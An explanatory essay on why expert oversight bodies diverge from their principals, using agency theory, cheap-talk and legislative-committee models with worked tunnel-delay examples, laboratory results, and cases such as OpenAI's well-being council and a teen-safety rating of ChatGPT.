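# How Expert Oversight Bodies Come to Disagree with the Leaders They Serve

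## What is an expert oversight body, and when does it diverge from its principal?

In January 2026, the psychologists and other researchers OpenAI had chosen to advise it on well-being unanimously opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company had already told them it would go ahead, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

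An expert oversight body is a standing committee, panel or team whose members are chosen for their knowledge and whose task is to review decisions or advise on them. Examples include scientific panels that advise ministers and audit departments inside companies. Parliamentary committees fit the definition more loosely, since their members are politicians first. Benda (1996), in *Committees in Legislatures*, found that members who stay on a permanent committee usually gain considerable expertise in its subject. Members of a temporary committee, which disbands when its work is done, do not necessarily gain such expertise.

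The principal is the person or body that creates the expert body, gives it its task and receives its advice. It may be a chamber of parliament, a minister, a board or a chief executive. The agent is whoever acts or advises on the principal's behalf. The agent usually knows things relevant to the decision that the principal does not, which is called an information asymmetry. This asymmetry is the reason for having experts, but it also creates problems between them and the principal.

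Divergence means a lasting gap between what the body recommends and what its principal wants to do, so a single quarrel is not enough. In February 2026 OpenAI was preparing another safety feature with the same council, as it wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A month later it put the erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely, according to the news report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

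### Weber's officials and the cost of agents

Max Weber gave the classic account of the asymmetry in *Economy and Society* (1921/22). He wrote that a political master, compared with trained officials, is a "dilettante facing the expert", and that it makes little difference whether the master is a king, a parliament or the voters. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Frederick the Great of Prussia's angry decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

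Weber described the permanent council as one way rulers tried to use experts without surrendering to them. Specialists submitted position papers, other members gave reasoned opinions, and the ruler approved or rejected the result. This let the ruler check one expert against another, though Weber thought it impossible to say in general how well it worked. He was more definite about an older institution, the council of elders. Rulers came and went while these councils stayed, so the councils "often usurped actual power", as the Roman Senate did. Weber expressly separated them from specialist councils, so his remark is more about permanence than technical knowledge. He also did not think that being indispensable makes anyone powerful, since slaves had been indispensable too. His account is a simplified model with historical illustrations, and it does not measure how often experts get their way.

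Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, restated the conflict as a matter of cost. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, a word that in their usage covers budgets, pay and operating rules as well as observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, which means guarantees of good conduct. Some gap will usually remain between what the agent decides and what would have served the principal best, and they call its value the residual loss. Hence:

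agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

A rational principal will stop adding monitoring when the extra effort would outweigh the benefit. Some divergence is therefore normal in delegation and does not by itself show that anyone has failed.

An expert oversight body is both a monitor and an agent. When a board pays a panel to monitor the managers, the panel's members have interests of their own, so the board must also decide how much to spend on monitoring them. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations contain this problem by separating the people who propose and carry out a decision from those who approve and monitor it.

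A purely advisory panel does not fit the strict definition of an agent, which requires some decision-making authority. The principal delegates only the fact-finding. But where the principal cannot check the findings, there may be little difference between supplying the facts and making the decision. Jensen and Meckling analysed only the owners and top managers of companies, but they held that the agency problem exists in every organisation, including universities, government bureaus and unions. They also warned against treating an organisation as a person with intentions. That warning applies to committees too, because what a panel "wants" is shorthand for whatever its members' votes and bargains produce.

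### Five features of design

How far a body can safely disagree with its principal depends on its design, especially who appoints and removes its members, who funds it, what information the members may see, whether they may publish, and whether they can block a decision.

Appointment can weaken oversight, as it did in Canada in the 1990s. The government chose the chairs of House of Commons committees from the majority party, Benda reports, and few served for more than two years. The post had become a proving ground for members who hoped for promotion, and chairs were not inclined to investigate the government that could promote them. Weber observed that elected officials are more independent than appointed ones because their superior did not give them the job and does not control their career.

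Financial dependence has a similar effect. Weber observed that only officials with private means can risk losing their posts, so a ruler who recruits people without property gains power over them. But a funder does not always get the verdict it would like. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American watchdog Common Sense Media, rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reported that OpenAI's affiliated nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, pays part of the institute's budget. The case is useful because the funder and the appointer, Common Sense Media, are different organisations. It is still only one case, and the foundation is only one of the institute's funders.

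The same dispute depended on access to OpenAI's records. Researchers posing as teenagers tried more than 4,000 prompts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. An outside tester cannot easily check this because the company holds the system's records. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, said he hoped OpenAI would share its data. Legislatures also differ in how much information their committees can demand. In the mid-1990s, Hungarian committees could require officials to testify and hand over documents, whereas the select committees of the British House of Commons, which examine the work of ministries, could not demand the government's own papers (Benda).

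Those British committees had few formal powers, yet Benda judged them quite effective at informing public debate, because they held public hearings and issued reports. Publishing lets a body reach the public as well as its principal. Even dissenting members of a United States congressional committee can do this, since the committee's report includes their views. OpenAI's advisers had no comparable outlet in this dispute, and the public learned of their objections from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Openness can also help the principal. Weber thought that a constitutional king controls his experts better than an absolute monarch does, because he learns things from public criticism that his officials would not tell him.

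An oversight body's relationship with its principal changes most when the body can block decisions. A principal can ignore advice and accept some embarrassment, but a veto forces the principal to bargain. Chairs of congressional committees could stop a bill by never putting it on the agenda. German committees could amend bills but could not stop them this way, and French committees had to report back within three months and could make only technical changes to the government's bills. OpenAI gave its council only an advisory role. The company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

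### Three sources of disagreement

An oversight body's design determines how forcefully it can object but does not explain why its members object. They might do so for three quite different reasons.

Members of an expert oversight body may disagree with their principal because they know something the principal does not. In that case the disagreement is about facts, and it would end if the principal learned and understood everything the members know.

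An expert body and its principal may want different things. Engineers may put more weight on safety than a minister does, and less on the opening date, and no amount of shared information will remove that difference. In formal models, the expert's bias is the distance between the outcome the expert wants and the outcome the principal wants. The term doesn't imply fault, and the expert may have better values than the principal.

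Or they may answer to someone else. A statute, a professional code or the public may have a claim on them that competes with the principal's. External auditors, who check a company's accounts from outside, are the standard case. Jensen and Meckling explain why managers would hire them voluntarily: creditors and shareholders want someone independent to vouch for the accounts. The managers choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor's word is worth buying only if investors believe that it does not depend on the managers. Weber's ideal official has a milder form of the same divided position, being loyal to the purpose of the office and not to the person in charge. (A trustee, who has authority to use their own judgement for a beneficiary, stands further still from the appointer's wishes.)

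Several of these reasons may apply at once. A doctor on a government panel may know more than the minister about a drug, fear its side effects more, and feel bound by a duty to patients.

### What the principal can infer from an unwelcome recommendation

A principal should usually defer to an oversight body that disagrees because it knows more, but has no such reason to defer to one that merely has different preferences. The two can be hard to tell apart because either can lead to the same recommendation.

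Suppose a transport minister wants to open a new rail tunnel, and a panel of engineers recommends delay. Before hearing from them, the minister believed there was a 20% chance of a serious fault, a 30% chance of only a minor fault, and a 50% chance of no fault. The engineers know which of the three is true. The minister would delay the opening for a serious fault but not for a minor one, and thinks the engineers are equally likely to apply the same standard or a stricter one, under which any fault justifies delay.

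Engineers who apply the minister's standard will recommend delay 20% of the time, and stricter engineers will do so 50% of the time. If the minister considers both kinds equally likely, he or she should expect a recommendation to delay 35% of the time. Serious faults account for 20 of those 35 percentage points, and strict engineers responding to minor faults account for the other 15. A recommendation to delay therefore raises the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 57% (20/35), but it also raises the chance that the engineers are stricter than the minister from 50% to 71% (25/35).

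So the minister has learned that the tunnel is probably dangerous and that the panel probably has different priorities. How alarmed the minister should be depends on their earlier opinion of the engineers. A minister who was 90% sure that the engineers were too strict would put the chance of a serious fault at 43%, while one who was certain they shared the official standard would put it at 100%.

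The minister can ask for reasons, but this helps only if someone in the ministry can judge them. Waiting to see what happens may not help either. If the minister accepts the delay, the engineers repair the fault and nobody finds out how bad it was. If the minister opens the tunnel and no accident follows, the fault may have been minor or the passengers lucky. A track record would be better evidence, because over many similar tunnels one kind of panel would object to a fifth and the other to half. But leaders seldom get many similar cases for their biggest decisions. A second panel may help, which is why the old rulers played experts off against each other, but the minister would then be unsure of both panels' priorities.

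A duty to another principal can be easier to recognise. If the law obliges the engineers to advise delay for any fault, their letter will look the same as one from a strict panel, but the minister can find the duty by reading the law. Loyalty to a profession or to "the public" is harder to identify, and members may sincerely describe their own preferences in those terms.

### Capture

An overseer can also fail by becoming too agreeable. Capture is an overseer's drift towards the interests of those it is meant to oversee. It differs from divergence, which is distance from the principal, but the two can occur together. If a minister appoints a panel to supervise an industry, for example, a captured panel may fight the minister constantly on the industry's behalf. When the principal is itself under review, as when a company appoints advisers to assess its own products, capture looks like agreement.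 The Canadian committee chairs were in much the same position, since they were supposed to hold the government to account but hoped for promotion from it.

Weber described a condition that favours capture, though he did not use that term. Businesses know their own field better than the officials who regulate them, because a firm's mistakes lose it money, while officials do not bear the cost of errors in their statistics. Firms can also keep their secrets more safely than a public authority can. An overseer in that position has to get many of its facts from the people it oversees.

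Capture is harder to notice than divergence, because an objection gives the leader a reason to ask why the experts object. In the tunnel example, if the engineers recommended opening the tunnel, the minister could rule out a serious fault, whichever of the two standards they applied. A panel captured by the construction company would recommend opening the tunnel no matter what it found. The chance of a serious fault would still be 20% after that recommendation, but the minister would believe it was zero.

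## What does a leader gain from experts who want something different?

The minister in the tunnel example did not know how strict the engineers were. Knowing would help, but even when a principal knows exactly how far an expert's wishes differ from his or her own, some of the expert's knowledge will not reach the principal. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much does. They studied what economists call cheap talk, which is advice that is free to give, that the listener cannot verify and that binds nobody.

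### How biased advice loses its detail

The simplest version of their model has one expert, one principal and one unknown number, θ, which economists call the state. θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expert observes θ and sends a message. The principal, who sees only the message, chooses an action a and loses (a − θ)², so the principal wants the action to match the state. The expert wants the action to be θ + b, where b is the bias, and loses (a − θ − b)². Both know b.

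In the tunnel example, θ could be the delay that repairs require, on a scale where 0 means no delay and 1 means ten months. If b is 0.1, the engineers always want a delay one month longer than the minister does. Because the losses are squared, a two-month error is four times as bad as a one-month error.

If the minister took the engineers' figures at face value, engineers who knew the repairs would take five months would report six. The minister knows their bias and would subtract a month, so the engineers would report seven. The minister can never trust an exact figure, because the engineers always gain by adding a little to it.

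A vague message can survive this problem. Suppose the engineers say only "short" or "long", and the minister responds with the middle of the range that each word covers. If the dividing line is at x, "short" leads to a delay of x/2 and "long" to a delay of (1 + x)/2. Engineers whose finding lies exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two words, or the line would move. They want x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between the two delays:

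x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the line between "short" and "long" falls at 0.3, or three months. The minister responds to "short" with a delay of 1.5 months (0.15) and to "long" with 6.5 months (0.65). If the engineers find that repairs require three months, they want four, which is 2.5 months from both delays. If they find two months, they want three, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so they truthfully say "short". If they find four, they want five and truthfully say "long". They would still like to exaggerate by a month, but saying "long" instead of "short" would add five months to the delay.

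"Long" covers seven of the ten months and is much vaguer than "short". With more than two messages, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which limits how many can fit between 0 and 1. The maximum, N(b), is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. Three messages become possible only when the bias falls below 1/12, or about 0.083. The principal's average loss with N messages is

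1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the principal would lose if the messages divided the range into equal parts, and the second is the extra loss because the parts are unequal.

Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this interval form under much more general assumptions about the state and the losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

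An equilibrium is a pair of habits that neither side would gain by changing alone, and the model has several. In one, the engineers give random advice and the minister ignores it. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the expert learns the state, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages. If both sides follow that equilibrium, the principal does better as their preferences converge. The model doesn't guarantee that they will find it, so N(b) is an upper limit on what rational, self-interested parties can communicate.

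### Advice, delegation or neither

With b = 0.1, the minister's average loss after hearing advice is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. A minister without advice would choose a delay of five months and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. So the engineers' advice removes more than 60% of the loss, even though the minister knows they want something different.

The minister would do even better by letting the engineers decide. They would always choose a delay one month too long, so the loss would be b², or 0.01. In months, the typical error (the square root of the average loss) is 2.9 with no advice, 1.8 with advice and exactly 1 if the engineers decide.

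| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Advice becomes worthless when b reaches 0.25, because the dividing line, ½ − 2b, is then zero and the engineers would say "long" whatever they found. Letting them decide still beats having no advice until b² reaches 1/12, which happens when b is about 0.289. Between those two values, the minister should ignore the engineers' advice but would still gain by letting them decide. Engineers hold information back when they only advise, but they use everything they know when they make the decision themselves, so the minister loses only from their bias.

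This is true at smaller biases too. With two messages, the loss from advice is always 1/48 more than the loss from delegation. With three or more, the second term of the formula alone is larger than b², the loss from delegation.

The engineers also do worse because they can't speak credibly. The minister allows for their bias, so on average the delay is only as long as required, and they don't get their extra month. Their average loss is about 0.041. If they could bind themselves to tell the truth, they would lose only 0.01 and the minister would lose nothing. They would therefore have good reason to spend money on what Jensen and Meckling call bonding.

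The case for delegation depends heavily on the leader knowing the experts' bias. Suppose the minister thinks the engineers are equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4. The average bias is 0.2, for which the table gives a loss of 0.04. But the minister's expected loss from delegating is the average of 0 and 0.16, or 0.08, which is hardly better than deciding alone. The model also assumes that the engineers always want one extra month, even when the repair is easy or the fault is dangerous, and it doesn't explain how experts come to have a bias.

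### Why a chamber might give up the right to amend

Legislatures have an option between taking advice and handing over the decision, called a closed rule. The chamber may only accept a committee's proposal or keep the status quo, whereas under an open rule it may amend the proposal freely. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision Making And Standing Committees*, used a version of the cheap-talk model to explain why a chamber would accept a closed rule.

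In their extended model, the committee starts out knowing as little as the chamber and must decide whether to spend resources to learn the state of the world. The chamber chooses the rule first. It can see whether the committee has studied the question, but not what the committee found.

The committee does the work of acquiring knowledge, but the chamber can then use that knowledge for its own ends. Hirsch and Shotts (2012) illustrate this in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power* with an example adapted from Krehbiel about the American defence budget during the Cold War. Hawks wanted overwhelming military superiority and doves wanted parity. If a hawkish committee discovered the true strength of the Soviet forces and a dovish chamber found out, the chamber could set a budget for exact parity. The committee would therefore want to exaggerate Soviet strength, and it would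 have less reason to investigate.

Now suppose a chamber sets the tunnel's delay, and a transport committee wants the delay to be one month longer than the chamber does (b = 0.1). Under the open rule, the chamber is in the minister's position and loses 0.031 if the committee has studied the question, or 0.083 if it has not. The committee gains as much from studying as the chamber does, about 0.053, so it will study only if the cost is lower than that. A study costing 0.07 would be worthwhile for the two together, since their combined gain is 0.105, but the committee would not do it.

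Suppose that, under the closed rule, the law already sets a delay of five months, which an uninformed chamber would choose anyway. If the repairs require less than four months or more than eight, the committee proposes one month more than necessary. The chamber can subtract a month to work out how long the repairs require, but it passes the bill because it cannot amend it and the bill is better than the existing law. If the repairs require between four and six months, the law stays as it is.

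When the repairs require between six and eight months, the committee always proposes nine. The chamber cannot tell where in that range the truth lies and is only just willing to accept the proposal. A more exact proposal would not be credible, because if the chamber accepted seven months, the committee would also propose seven when the repairs required only five and a half.

The chamber's average loss under this arrangement is about 0.015, half its loss under the open rule. The committee's gain from studying rises to 0.088, so a study costing 0.07 now goes ahead, and the chamber's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.015. By giving up the right to amend, the chamber in effect gives the committee influence in return for its expertise.

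In exchange, the chamber accepts a delay that is on average one month longer than it would like. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that this exchange is worthwhile with a moderate committee, however much effort study takes. Their formulas put the limit at a bias of about 0.16 in this example. With a more extreme committee, the chamber should choose the closed rule only if the committee would not otherwise study the question. If study takes little effort, the committee will do it under the open rule anyway, so the chamber doesn't need to give anything up. They thought the open rule was always better with a very extreme committee.

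The chamber has to promise a closed rule before the committee does its work, but Hirsch and Shotts point out that the United States Congress usually grants a rule after a committee has written its bill. By then the committee has already done the work of gaining its expertise, and the chamber may be tempted to amend the bill.

### Expertise that fits only one policy

Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that what a committee learns is equally useful for any policy. An estimate of Soviet military strength, for example, is as useful to hawks as to doves. But much expertise is more useful for some policies than others, and Hirsch and Shotts showed that this can reverse the argument for a closed rule.

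Two examples come from the American health care reforms of 2009. Negotiators in the Senate Finance Committee worked out how to make Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pay for treatment more efficiently. Liberals, moderates and conservatives could all have used those savings. Another Senate committee worked out how to design a public insurance plan, which was useful only to people writing a bill that included one.

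In their model, a committee can work to improve the quality of a policy, which everybody values and the chamber can observe. If the improvement would survive an amendment, the chamber sometimes has to promise a closed rule to get the committee to work, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. If the improvement belongs to one policy only, the chamber never benefits from granting a closed rule, because the committee then does less work to get its way. Under an open rule, a committee that wants an unusual policy has to make its bill so good that the chamber would rather pass it unchanged than lose the quality by moving it closer to the chamber's own views.

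Hirsch and Shotts also show that a chamber may want a committee of preference outliers, members whose views lie far from those of the chamber as a whole. Such members care more about pulling policy in their direction, so they work harder to do it. The leader, here the chamber, therefore gains from the disagreement itself.

Because nothing is secret in Hirsch and Shotts's model, it explains why biased experts might work hard but not whether they would report honestly. A real committee may need encouragement to do both. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model is the better guide if the committee's main job is to estimate the size of a problem, and Hirsch and Shotts's is better if it is to design a workable solution.

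Leaders may also want a biased committee when it has to get its information from someone with interests of their own. In *Legislative committees as information intermediaries*, Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013) considered a chamber that appoints a committee to learn the facts from a lobbyist and propose a bill. They found that a biased committee can be the chamber's best choice. They also found that whether the chamber should keep the power to amend the bill depends on the lobbyist's bias.

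### Two experts with opposite aims

Weber described rulers who checked one expert against another. The cheap-talk model can express this idea precisely, with one expert who wants more than the principal does and another who wants less by the same amount. Gilligan and Krehbiel analysed this case in 1989, and Battaglini, Lai and colleagues later studied it in a laboratory in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2016).

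Suppose the minister consults the engineers, who want an extra month of delay, and a contractor, who wants a month less. Both know how long the repairs will take, and they report separately. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the minister believes them if their reports are consistent. If the reports conflict, the minister ignores both and chooses five months.

That response is enough to keep both experts honest in many cases. If the repairs require eight months, the contractor would like seven. Contradicting the engineers would lead to a delay of five months, which is further from seven than eight is, so the contractor tells the truth. But if the repairs require six months, the contractor would like five and can get that by disagreeing with the engineers. The minister therefore learns the truth when the repairs require less than three months or more than seven. Otherwise, the minister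 learns only that they require between three and seven months. The average loss is 0.005, compared with 0.031 when the engineers are the only advisers.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, objected that the principal can respond to a disagreement more cleverly. The minister could choose a delay based on both conflicting reports, so that whichever expert had misreported would regret it. Neither expert would then want to mislead, and the minister would always learn the state, as long as the bias was no more than 0.25.

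This reverses part of Gilligan and Krehbiel's case for restrictive rules, their conclusion that with two opposed experts a closed rule conveys more information than an open one. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibria, only the open rule can convey everything. Krishna and Morgan agreed that the closed rule conveys more when the committee's members all lean the same way. They also found, going further than Gilligan and Krehbiel, that the chamber then gains more from the added information than it loses under the closed rule, however far apart the committee's and chamber's preferences are.

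The same model produces both results because it doesn't determine what people will believe when they hear something they did not expect. Gilligan and Krehbiel chose a simple belief, while Krishna and Morgan chose the one that gets the most information out of the experts. Battaglini and colleagues thought the second choice was more appealing in theory but might be too complicated for people to follow in practice.

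Krishna and Morgan's result also requires that both experts observe the state perfectly. Lu (2017) studied equilibria that would survive if experts might sometimes observe it with error, and found that the principal can no longer learn everything. Advice becomes coarse again, as it is with one expert. Consulting experts with small, opposite biases still helps. Lu's assumption seems closer to real advisory work, where two honest specialists may well disagree because one has made a mistake.

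### What happened in the laboratory

Researchers who study real legislatures rarely know what committee members knew, so they usually test theories indirectly, for example by checking whether committee members' preferences are far from those of the legislature as a whole. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the true state of the world and can compare it with what the experts report.

Battaglini and colleagues' 2016 draft reports on an experiment with 350 undergraduates in 20 sessions at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the main version, two students played experts and a third played the decision-maker. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it only to the experts. Each expert sent a message, and the decision-maker then chose a number. The closer that choice was to a player's ideal, the more the player earned. The decision-maker's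 ideal was the number drawn. One expert's ideal was higher and the other's was lower, by 10 points in some sessions and 20 in others (biases of 0.1 and 0.2).

Some groups used an open rule, which let the decision-maker choose any number. Others used a closed rule, which limited the choice to one expert's proposal or a status quo of 50. For comparison, the researchers also ran the open rule with only one expert. The draft's open-rule results, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, are as follows.

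| Advisers | Bias | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| One expert | 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| Two opposed experts | 0.1 | 0.005 (Gilligan and Krehbiel) or 0 (Krishna and Morgan) | 0.009 |
| Two opposed experts | 0.2 | 0.043 (Gilligan and Krehbiel) or 0 (Krishna and Morgan) | 0.031 |

More extreme experts conveyed less information under both rules, and decision-makers earned less as a result. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018), the published version of the study, reports the same finding. This finding counts against Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for the open rule, in which the size of the bias should make no difference up to 0.25.

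Single experts were much more informative than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. Earlier experiments had found the same thing, which economists call overcommunication. This weakens the argument for delegating the decision to the expert. In theory, a decision-maker who let the expert decide would have lost 0.010 at the smaller bias and 0.040 at the larger one. Students who took advice but made the decision themselves lost about the same, 0.013 and 0.038.

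A second expert helped less than either theory predicts. The average loss was lower with two experts than with one, but the difference was not statistically significant at either level of bias. The experiment in the draft had only four independent groups of students for each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Battaglini and colleagues (2017) note that a second expert did help in another experiment, in which the decision-maker had more than one thing to find out.

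They call their explanation a confusion effect. Students who received one recommendation tended to follow it, while those who received two conflicting ones often ignored both and chose a number close to 50. At the larger bias, decision-makers with two advisers chose a number within one point of 50 in 31% of cases when the true number lay between 40 and 60, and in 18% of cases when it lay between 20 and 80. Most choices were therefore not this close to 50, and the draft reports that many decision-makers chose a number near the average of the two messages.

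Some of these choices may not have come from confusion. At the larger bias, the expert who wanted a high number tended to send 100 whenever the truth was above 30, and the expert who wanted a low number tended to send 0 whenever it was below 70. A student who received 100 and 0 and averaged them would choose 50, just like one who ignored both messages. A student who had worked out the experts' habits would also choose 50, because that pair of messages only narrows the number to between 30 and 70.

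The 2016 draft reported some evidence that the closed rule conveyed more information than the open rule, but the 2017 revision found none. In both the draft and the published article, the closed rule let the expert who made the proposal move the outcome toward his or her own preference. According to the published article, this drawback outweighed any advantage in information at the smaller bias. Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 model also ranks the open rule above the closed rule at a bias of 0.1, with predicted losses of 0.005 and 0.007 respectively.

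None of this tests their 1987 argument that a chamber can encourage a committee to acquire expertise by giving up the right to amend the committee's proposals. The experts in the laboratory learned the state of the world for free, and no group combined a single expert with a closed rule, which bars amendments.

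## How does a permanent body come to have its own agenda?

The cheap-talk models assume an expert who already knows the facts and wants something different from the principal. Members of a real committee take years to gain their knowledge, and the body's aims can shift during that time. The shift may come from which members stay, what motivates them to learn, how they come to see themselves, and who outside the body relies on them.

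### Who stays

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a legislature and a single official over two terms of office. The official may be a zealot, who cares about policy for its own sake, or a slacker, who cares only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell which it has hired.

In each term the legislature sets the official's discretion, D, and the official chooses a policy, x, anywhere between −D and D. The outcome is

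y = x + ω

where ω stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the condition of the rock around a tunnel. It is zero on average. The legislature wants y to be zero, while a zealot wants it to be somewhat higher.

The legislature first chooses D. The official then decides whether to become an expert, at cost c, by learning ω before choosing x. At the end of the term, the official either tries to stay or leaves for a better-paid job. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability ρ, which represents job security. A newcomer replaces anyone who leaves. The legislature can see whether a returning official has become an expert, and it sets the second term's D accordingly.

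Slackers, who care only about pay, always leave because the other job pays more. Zealots, who also care about policy, leave too if they have not become experts, since a newcomer would do the work just as well. Those who have become experts may stay, because otherwise policy would pass to someone who might know nothing about it. The remaining officials therefore care more about policy than the original group did, even though nobody has changed their mind.

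The same sorting could change a committee quickly. Suppose half of a ten-member committee are zealots, all the slackers leave after one term, and four of the five zealots stay. If half of the six newcomers are zealots, the committee now has seven. If the same rates held every term, the number of zealots would level off at just over eight.

Officials' views differ from politicians'. Gailmard and Patty cite research on senior American officials, which found that career staff were at their most conservative late in Ronald Reagan's presidency, but even then were much more liberal than the Congress of the 2000s. The findings don't explain how this gap arose. Liberals may have been more eager to join the government, or the work may have changed people's views.

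### Why only zealots become experts

Suppose the official sets safety rules for tunnels, and y measures how strict the rules are in practice, with 0 as the legislature's ideal. Depending on the rock, the standard rule is 10 points too lax, exactly right or 10 points too strict, with equal probability. A zealot wants the rules 2 points stricter than the legislature does.

If the legislature allows no discretion, the official applies the standard rule and the outcome misses the legislature's ideal by 6.7 points on average. If the official is a zealot who knows the rock, the legislature does best by allowing adjustments of up to 10 points. The outcome is then 2 points too strict in two of the three cases. In the third it is exactly right, because the 10-point limit keeps the official from adding the extra 2 points. The average miss falls to 1.3 points.

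A zealot with the same discretion but no knowledge of the rock would miss their own ideal by 6.7 points on average, compared with 0.7 for one who had studied it. Studying therefore brings a zealot 6 points closer to that ideal each term. If the effort of studying is equivalent to losing 8 points, one term is not enough to justify it.

A second term adds less than another 6 points. If half of all newcomers are zealots who would study the rock, an expert who leaves can still expect half of the benefit, or 3 points. Staying adds the other 3 points, minus half a point for the salary sacrifice, for a gain of 2.5. If ρ is the chance of keeping the job, the zealot will study only if 6 + 2.5ρ is at least 8, so ρ must be at least 80%.

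Gailmard and Patty conclude that an expert civil service needs both secure tenure and discretion. If the legislature allowed no discretion, officials could never act on what they had learned, and without tenure, a single term would be too short to make the effort of learning worthwhile. Discretion works as a reward that only zealots value.

Once the legislature knows that the official is an expert, it gains by letting the official use that expertise, so it does not have to promise this discretion in advance. This makes the reward more believable than a promised closed rule, which a chamber may be tempted to withdraw. Newcomers never receive more discretion than proven experts, because some of them will be slackers who know nothing. In the tunnel example, newcomers and proven experts have the same limit.

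The legislature would do best with an expert slacker, who would have no reason to move the outcome away from zero. This is the old ideal of neutral competence, in which officials know their subject and carry out whatever policy their political leaders choose. But it is not an equilibrium, because a slacker would lose 8 points by becoming an expert and gain nothing in return. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have either "politicized competence" or no competence.

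It will sometimes prefer to have no experts. If zealots' wishes are too far from its own, the harm they would do with their discretion outweighs the value of their knowledge. If ω hardly varies, there is little to learn. Expertise also disappears when it costs too much, when government pay is too far below the alternative, or when jobs are insecure. It disappears too when nearly everyone is a zealot, because each can leave the work of acquiring it to a successor. In the tunnel example, this happens once zealots make up more than 58% of newcomers, even if jobs are completely secure.

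The argument against neutral competence assumes that the legislature cannot pay people directly for becoming experts, and that the zealots want something different from the legislature. Gailmard and Patty defend the first assumption by pointing out that the American civil service had only recently begun to use performance pay, and on a small scale, and that bonuses for studying would be useless if nobody could observe who had studied. The second assumption matters because zealots who wanted the same thing as the legislature would become experts and carry out its wishes exactly.

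### From one official to a part-time panel

The official in the model has one job and makes decisions alone. Members of a part-time panel usually have another job, share the work and can only give advice, so parts of the argument are weaker for them.

Slackers have less reason to leave a part-time panel, because they can stay without giving up a better salary. If membership brings fees or prestige, they may stay for years. Unpaid work could still deter them from joining, in which case the sorting would happen at entry.

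Panel members also arrive with knowledge that their careers have already rewarded. A geologist who does not care about tunnels may still be an excellent geologist, so neutral competence is more plausible on a panel than in a government department. But a career in geology does not teach the history of this tunnel or how the ministry makes decisions, and that knowledge may be worth little elsewhere. Gailmard and Patty say their results hold as long as a skill loses part of its value when the official leaves.

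*Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) extends the model to skills that private employers want. Both slackers and zealots learn these skills, but the slackers then leave for jobs elsewhere, while the zealots stay if pay and promotion rules are suitable. The paper uses two parts of the US Treasury as an example. In 2011, 8.7% of staff left the office that examines banks, compared with 4.6% at the office that manages the public debt, where skills have less value outside. Bank examiners take a demanding professional examination early in their first ten years, and many of those who left did so during that decade. The model predicts this pattern, but staff records cannot show whether the people who stayed cared more about policy.

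A panel's members can also leave the work to each other. If one engineer's study informs the whole panel, the others benefit without doing anything. An engineer who expected to change the panel's recommendation only one time in ten would value the study at about 0.6 points a term instead of 6.

An advisory panel formally has no discretion, so its members can hope to influence policy only if the principal is likely to follow their advice.

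### Real authority without the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how advisers can have that kind of influence by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister who knows little about tunnels has the right to reject the engineers' proposal but will usually approve it, for fear of choosing something worse.

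In their model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike to them, and some would be very harmful. Each can work to find out what the projects would bring. The agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E. If the principal succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, assuming it is good enough for her on average. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

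The principal receives B from her favourite project and, on average, αB from the agent's. He receives b from his favourite and βb from hers. The numbers α and β measure how well their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of their efforts, their expected benefits are

principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB

agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb

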